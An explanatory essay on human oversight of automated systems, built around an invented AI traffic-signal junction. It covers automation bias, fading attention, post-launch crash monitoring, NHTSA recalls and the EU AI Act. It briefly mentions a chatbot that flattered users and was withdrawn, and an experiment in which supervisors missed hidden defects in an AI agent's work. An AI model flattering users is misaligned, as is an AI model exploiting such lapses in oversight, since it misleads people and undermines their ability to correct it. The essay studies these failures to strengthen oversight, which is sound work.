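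At the invented junction, a useful safeguard would be a sensor that keeps cars at a red light until the crosswalk is empty. Britain's Puffin crossings work this way, up to a maximum time. In 2011, the Transport Research Laboratory reported fewer injury crashes after councils converted older crossings to Puffins, though the conversions also changed the signals in other ways. A false alarm delays drivers by only a few seconds. If the sensor misses someone, they still get the crossing's minimum time, but a person who needs longer is no better protected than before.

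## Can people and regulators notice the harm and correct it?

A sensor that holds cars until a crosswalk is empty protects slow walkers because an engineer knew in advance that they were in danger. When nobody has foreseen a danger, people have to notice the harm and correct it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions for these people. Someone in the loop approves each decision, someone on the loop watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and someone over the loop sets the objective and reviews overall results. For the city's lights, these might be an engineer who approves every timing change, an operator who monitors traffic, and a manager who reads the yearly crash figures.

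### Why supervisors accept wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes the error of following wrong advice despite having contrary information from the error of failing to act because the machine gave no alert.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. This table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

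| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The AI product was simulated, and few hospitals would keep one that was wrong 30% of the time, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain.

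AI feedback can make a supervisor more accurate on average but less accurate when the AI is wrong, which is when the supervisor is needed. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-ray images were 13.4 percentage points more accurate after correct AI feedback than they had been alone, and 4.8 points less accurate after incorrect feedback. At those rates, the feedback helps on average if it is right more than about 26 percent of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points when it was wrong, the threshold is about 42 percent.

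Other studies are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who judged matters they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The mammography experiment shows that expertise alone isn't enough to prevent automation bias, but people probably check more carefully when they know the work and care about the result.

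People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The experiment didn't test whether people miss a problem when the machine gives no warning, the error that matters most at a junction whose software never reports on pedestrians.

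Designers can reduce automation bias somewhat. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, so an override should be as easy as an approval. Warnings about errors also help, according to *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a study of 175 students that used an invented disease. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that withholding the machine's least certain advice reduced the harm overall but led to more missed cases.

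### Why attention fades

The supervisor of a reliable system has little to do, and people are bad at staying alert for rare events. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton asked people to monitor a simulated self-driving car for 40 minutes and press a button whenever another vehicle had stopped in a dangerous position at a junction. *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a summary of the experiment, reports that the 22 young adults detected 30 percent fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning and found the task stressful.

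*Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviewed 20 studies of partly automated driving. Most of the usual decline in attention happens within the first 15 minutes. One analysis cited in the review found that drivers of a partly automated car had to intervene only every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two and a half to four hours at 60 mph.

Attention did not decline on every measure. When drivers had to tell two sounds apart and respond to one, their reactions did not consistently slow. Drivers told to watch for red cars or a certain billboard also showed no significant slowing. McWilliams and Ward suggest that some of these tasks may have kept the drivers alert. If so, a supervisor with regular, meaningful work should do better than one who only watches.

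A trivial task is not enough to keep a person attentive. Drivers of some trains must press a pedal or button at intervals to show that they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) explains that this can become so automatic that drivers keep pressing after they have stopped paying proper attention.

Even a supervisor who is looking at the hazard may not act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, drivers on a test track supervised a very reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been told what the automation could not do. Still, 21 of the 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

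Drivers do better when the car requests a takeover. In a related experiment, the car did so shortly before the hazard came into view, and every driver resumed control. But a car can only request a takeover for a problem it detects, and an objective that leaves out pedestrians gives the controller no basis for warning about them.

Supervisors of AI agents have similar trouble. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people checked an agent's work, which sometimes contained a hidden defect. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed one task correctly in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a single good result may make people relax. Participants often felt confident after missing a defect, so a supervisor's confidence is poor evidence that the supervision works.

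### What a supervisor needs

The time a supervisor has to respond varies widely. Uber's operator would have had a few seconds even if she had been watching the road, while an engineer responsible for traffic lights has months. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that studies disagree on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse, and that the effect may depend on the task.

The engineer is more likely to lack information. If her screen shows only vehicle delay, which is what the controller is optimising, she will miss harm that vehicle delay doesn't measure. She needs figures from outside the objective, such as how often someone is still in the road when the cars get a green light.

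She also needs the authority to act on what she sees. An engineer whose manager judges her by traffic delays may hesitate to lengthen a crossing time, especially if she has to justify every added second but not a decision to leave the timing alone. The city could let her restore the old timings immediately and discuss the change afterwards.

Finally, people need something safe to switch to when they intervene. Yu and colleagues list emergency modes and taking a system offline among the ways to reduce risk during operation. Traffic signals at a junction can fall back on a fixed timing plan, but a car on a busy highway has no equally simple option, so its supervisor may need more skill when there is the least time to act.

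### Why approving each action misses the harm

A city might require a person to approve every timing change. Suppose the hypothetical junction runs a 90-second signal cycle, or about 350,000 cycles a year. In each cycle, the controller generates a request to shorten the crossing time, which would save about 21 drivers one second each. At $20 an hour, the total time saved per cycle is worth about 12 cents.

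The shorter crossing adds about 23 cents in expected crash costs, which outweighs its benefit, so the engineer should refuse it. But she could not see this by watching one cycle, because the chance of an extra injury crash is only about 1 in 876,000. She could approve every request for two and a half years before the expected number of extra crashes reached one, and she could not identify which crash was the extra one. At five seconds per approval, she would also spend nearly 490 hours a year on a single junction.

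Her judgement is much more useful if she approves the timing plan instead. She can then see that the crossing time would shrink in every cycle and check whether people could still walk across in time. If she misses the problem and approves the plan, only pooled crash records are likely to reveal the harm.

### How to look for harm after launch

The city should start looking for harms before launch, when it can still choose its measures of success without knowing the results. If it waits, it will be tempted to report whatever improved. The measures also have to cover harms outside the system's objective. Those reported for Moreton Bay's AI traffic lights did not. Similarly, the headline benefit in U.S. DOT's *Study Found Predictive Tool Improved Signal Maintenance Effort* (2025) is a rise in the share of vehicles arriving on a green light, from 79 to 87 percent.

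For the invented junction, the list should include pedestrian injuries, crashes on the side street and crashes involving turning vehicles. Because these events are rare, the city also needs indicators of danger that occur more often. Many American cities have software that records when lights change and when vehicles arrive, and produces reports for engineers. The National Academies' *Crash Modification Factors for Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026) examined whether such reports can predict crashes, using data from 42 junctions in three states.

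The researchers found more crashes where more drivers entered on yellow, where more had to wait through an extra cycle, and where drivers turning left had fewer gaps in oncoming traffic. By the study's formula, on a road with a 40 mph limit, crashes between left-turning and oncoming vehicles would be about 56 percent more frequent if the gaps allowed 500 left turns an hour instead of 1,000. A report on gaps might therefore have given an early warning in Park City, where the adaptive lights left drivers less protected time to turn left. Better flow sometimes went with greater safety, since junctions where more vehicles arrived on green had fewer crashes. The study compared different junctions, so other differences between them may explain part of these patterns.

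The number of vehicles entering a junction on red turned out to be a misleading warning sign. Junctions with higher counts appeared to have fewer crashes, but the detectors could not reliably exclude drivers turning right on red, which is usually legal in the United States, so the researchers dropped the measure. A city that trusted it might have encouraged more vehicles to enter on red.

### Did monitoring the signals reduce crashes?

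The National Academies study also followed six roads where engineers began using these reports to manage the signals. The software does not change the timings itself, so the study tested the effect of giving people better information. The researchers matched each road with a similar one that did not use the reports, and compared about three years before the change with two or three years after it.

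| Road | Change in recorded crashes per year | Factor for all crashes | Factor for fatal and injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 29, Virginia | −28% | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| SR 650, Virginia | −36% | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| SR 71, Utah | −23% | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SR 266, Utah | −5% | 1.22 | 1.08 |
| SR 8 (north), Georgia | −5% | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| SR 8 (south), Georgia | +15% | 1.34 | 1.22 |

Recorded crashes fell on five of the six roads, so most of these agencies could have announced a success, even though comparisons gave less favorable results. On SR 71, crashes fell by 23 percent, but they fell by about as much on the matched road. On the northern part of SR 8, traffic dropped from about 30,000 vehicles a day to 25,000, and crashes should have fallen much further than they did.

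The differences between the roads are too large to be due to chance, and the researchers could not explain them. For fatal and injury crashes, the combined factor was 1.105, with a 95 percent range of about 0.97 to 1.24, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 3 percent to a rise of about 24 percent.

Several problems make it hard to attribute the increases to the monitoring. The pandemic disrupted traffic during the study, and Utah raised the amount of damage that makes a crash reportable from $1,000 to $2,500. Two of the matched roads were too different to use in the main comparison, and four of the six monitored roads had oddities in their crash data. The researchers also could not measure how often each agency had changed its timings, so the study can't show whether engineers gave up safety for better flow.

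The research gives little support to the idea that more information automatically makes roads safer. The researchers think the outcome depends on how an agency uses the reports, and they advise agencies to keep checking crashes and warning signs after launch. National Academies' *Evaluating the Safety Effects of Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026), a companion guide, explains how.

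A city with 100 similar junctions could get clearer evidence by giving the new timings to 50 of them, chosen at random. The city would detect a doubling of injury crashes in about three months, using the standard test applied earlier to the invented junction. A rise from 2.0 to 2.4 injury crashes a year at each junction would take a little over four years to detect, and would cause about 86 extra crashes in that time. Because small rises take so long to detect, the more frequent warning signs matter despite their flaws.

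The city should also decide in advance what result would make it restore the old timings, and keep those timings ready. OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering chatbot within days partly because it still had the previous model.

### Crash reports and recalls in the United States

The US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies since 2021 to report crashes involving self-driving cars or advanced driver assistance. Under rules in effect since June 2025, a company has five days to report a serious crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Serious crashes include those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, involve a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. Companies report many less serious crashes of self-driving cars monthly.

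The reports are public, so outsiders can check some of what companies claim. But companies do not have to report how many miles their cars drove, and without that nobody can calculate a crash rate. The reports also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash, such as the Waymo cars' illegal passes of school buses in Austin. The system also relies on companies to report honestly. In 2024 NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million because its early reports had not mentioned that its car dragged a pedestrian.

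Incident databases cover more kinds of system and are useful for learning what can go wrong, but they can't show how often it does, because they depend largely on what journalists write about. The OECD's entry *Study Warns Non-Connected Self-Driving Cars May Increase Traffic Congestion* describes a computer simulation in which cautious self-driving cars slowed traffic. Software labelled it an "AI hazard", although no real car was involved. A real rise from 2.0 to 2.4 injury crashes a year at one junction would probably never appear, because no single crash would look like news about AI.

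NHTSA's strongest tool is the recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell the agency within five working days and repair the vehicles for free. If the manufacturer disputes the defect, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. Recalls can also address a badly chosen objective. Tesla's rolling stops led to a recall even though they worked as its engineers intended.

NHTSA's recall authority covers only vehicles and their equipment, so the agency can't recall a city's traffic lights if they give pedestrians too little time. The city or state has to notice the problem and act, and it may be the same body that bought the lights to reduce delay.

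### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists safety components in the management and operation of road traffic among its high-risk uses. The original text's definition of a safety component includes one whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. A learned signal controller would probably qualify, although a supplier might argue that it only improves flow and that separate hardware protects the public. Older adaptive systems that follow rules written entirely by engineers may not count as AI. Self-driving cars mostly come under separate EU rules on vehicle approval.

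For high-risk systems, the Act requires suppliers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health and safety, test the system, and keep reviewing the risks with data from actual use. These duties apply even when the system works as intended, so a supplier could not ignore short crossing times.

The Act also requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, override it and stop it safely, and the law specifically mentions automation bias. Organisations that use the system must choose supervisors with suitable training and authority. These duties closely match what the experiments suggest supervisors need, but a company could formally comply by providing a stop button and a training course.

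Suppliers must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of learning about them. These reports should reveal a case like the Cruise dragging, but they are less likely to reveal a small rise in ordinary crashes, because the supplier would have to find a probable link between its system and a particular injury.

These duties were not yet in force for road traffic in October 2026. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028.

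### Do these rules work?

Supporters can point to Cruise and Tesla, which corrected their software across whole fleets. This is much faster than asking owners to bring in their cars one by one. Public crash reports also give companies a reason to fix problems before outsiders find them. Rules that apply before launch should help with dangers that a few hours of careful questioning would reveal.

Critics can answer that recalls come after the public has been exposed to the risk. Tesla's rolling-stop feature was available for about 15 months before the recall. A correction may also fail if it depends on better supervision by drivers. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to keep drivers more attentive while using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, partly because cars with the update had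 still crashed.

Rules can also do harm by delaying a useful system. If Waymo's cars cause far fewer serious injuries than human drivers, as the company's researchers found, every month of unnecessary delay means more people are seriously injured. The European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties largely because the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. Opponents objected that people would go without protection for longer. Both concerns are reasonable, and a short, specific requirement such as reporting pedestrian injuries would be much less burdensome than a full approval process.

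There is little direct evidence about the overall effect of either set of rules. NHTSA began collecting crash reports while driverless fleets were still small, so there is no good earlier period for comparison. The European duties have not started.

Research on human oversight gives more reason to doubt that people can notice and correct the harm. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to make pretrial decisions with or without an algorithm's risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the score did not make their decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened racial disparities. In 2022, Green reviewed 41 policies that relied on people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people generally could not do what the policies expected. He argued that such policies can also make a bad system look acceptable.

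Green proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before relying on it. A city could test its oversight of traffic lights by adding a few dangerous timing plans to the ordinary ones its engineers review and counting how many of the dangerous ones they reject.
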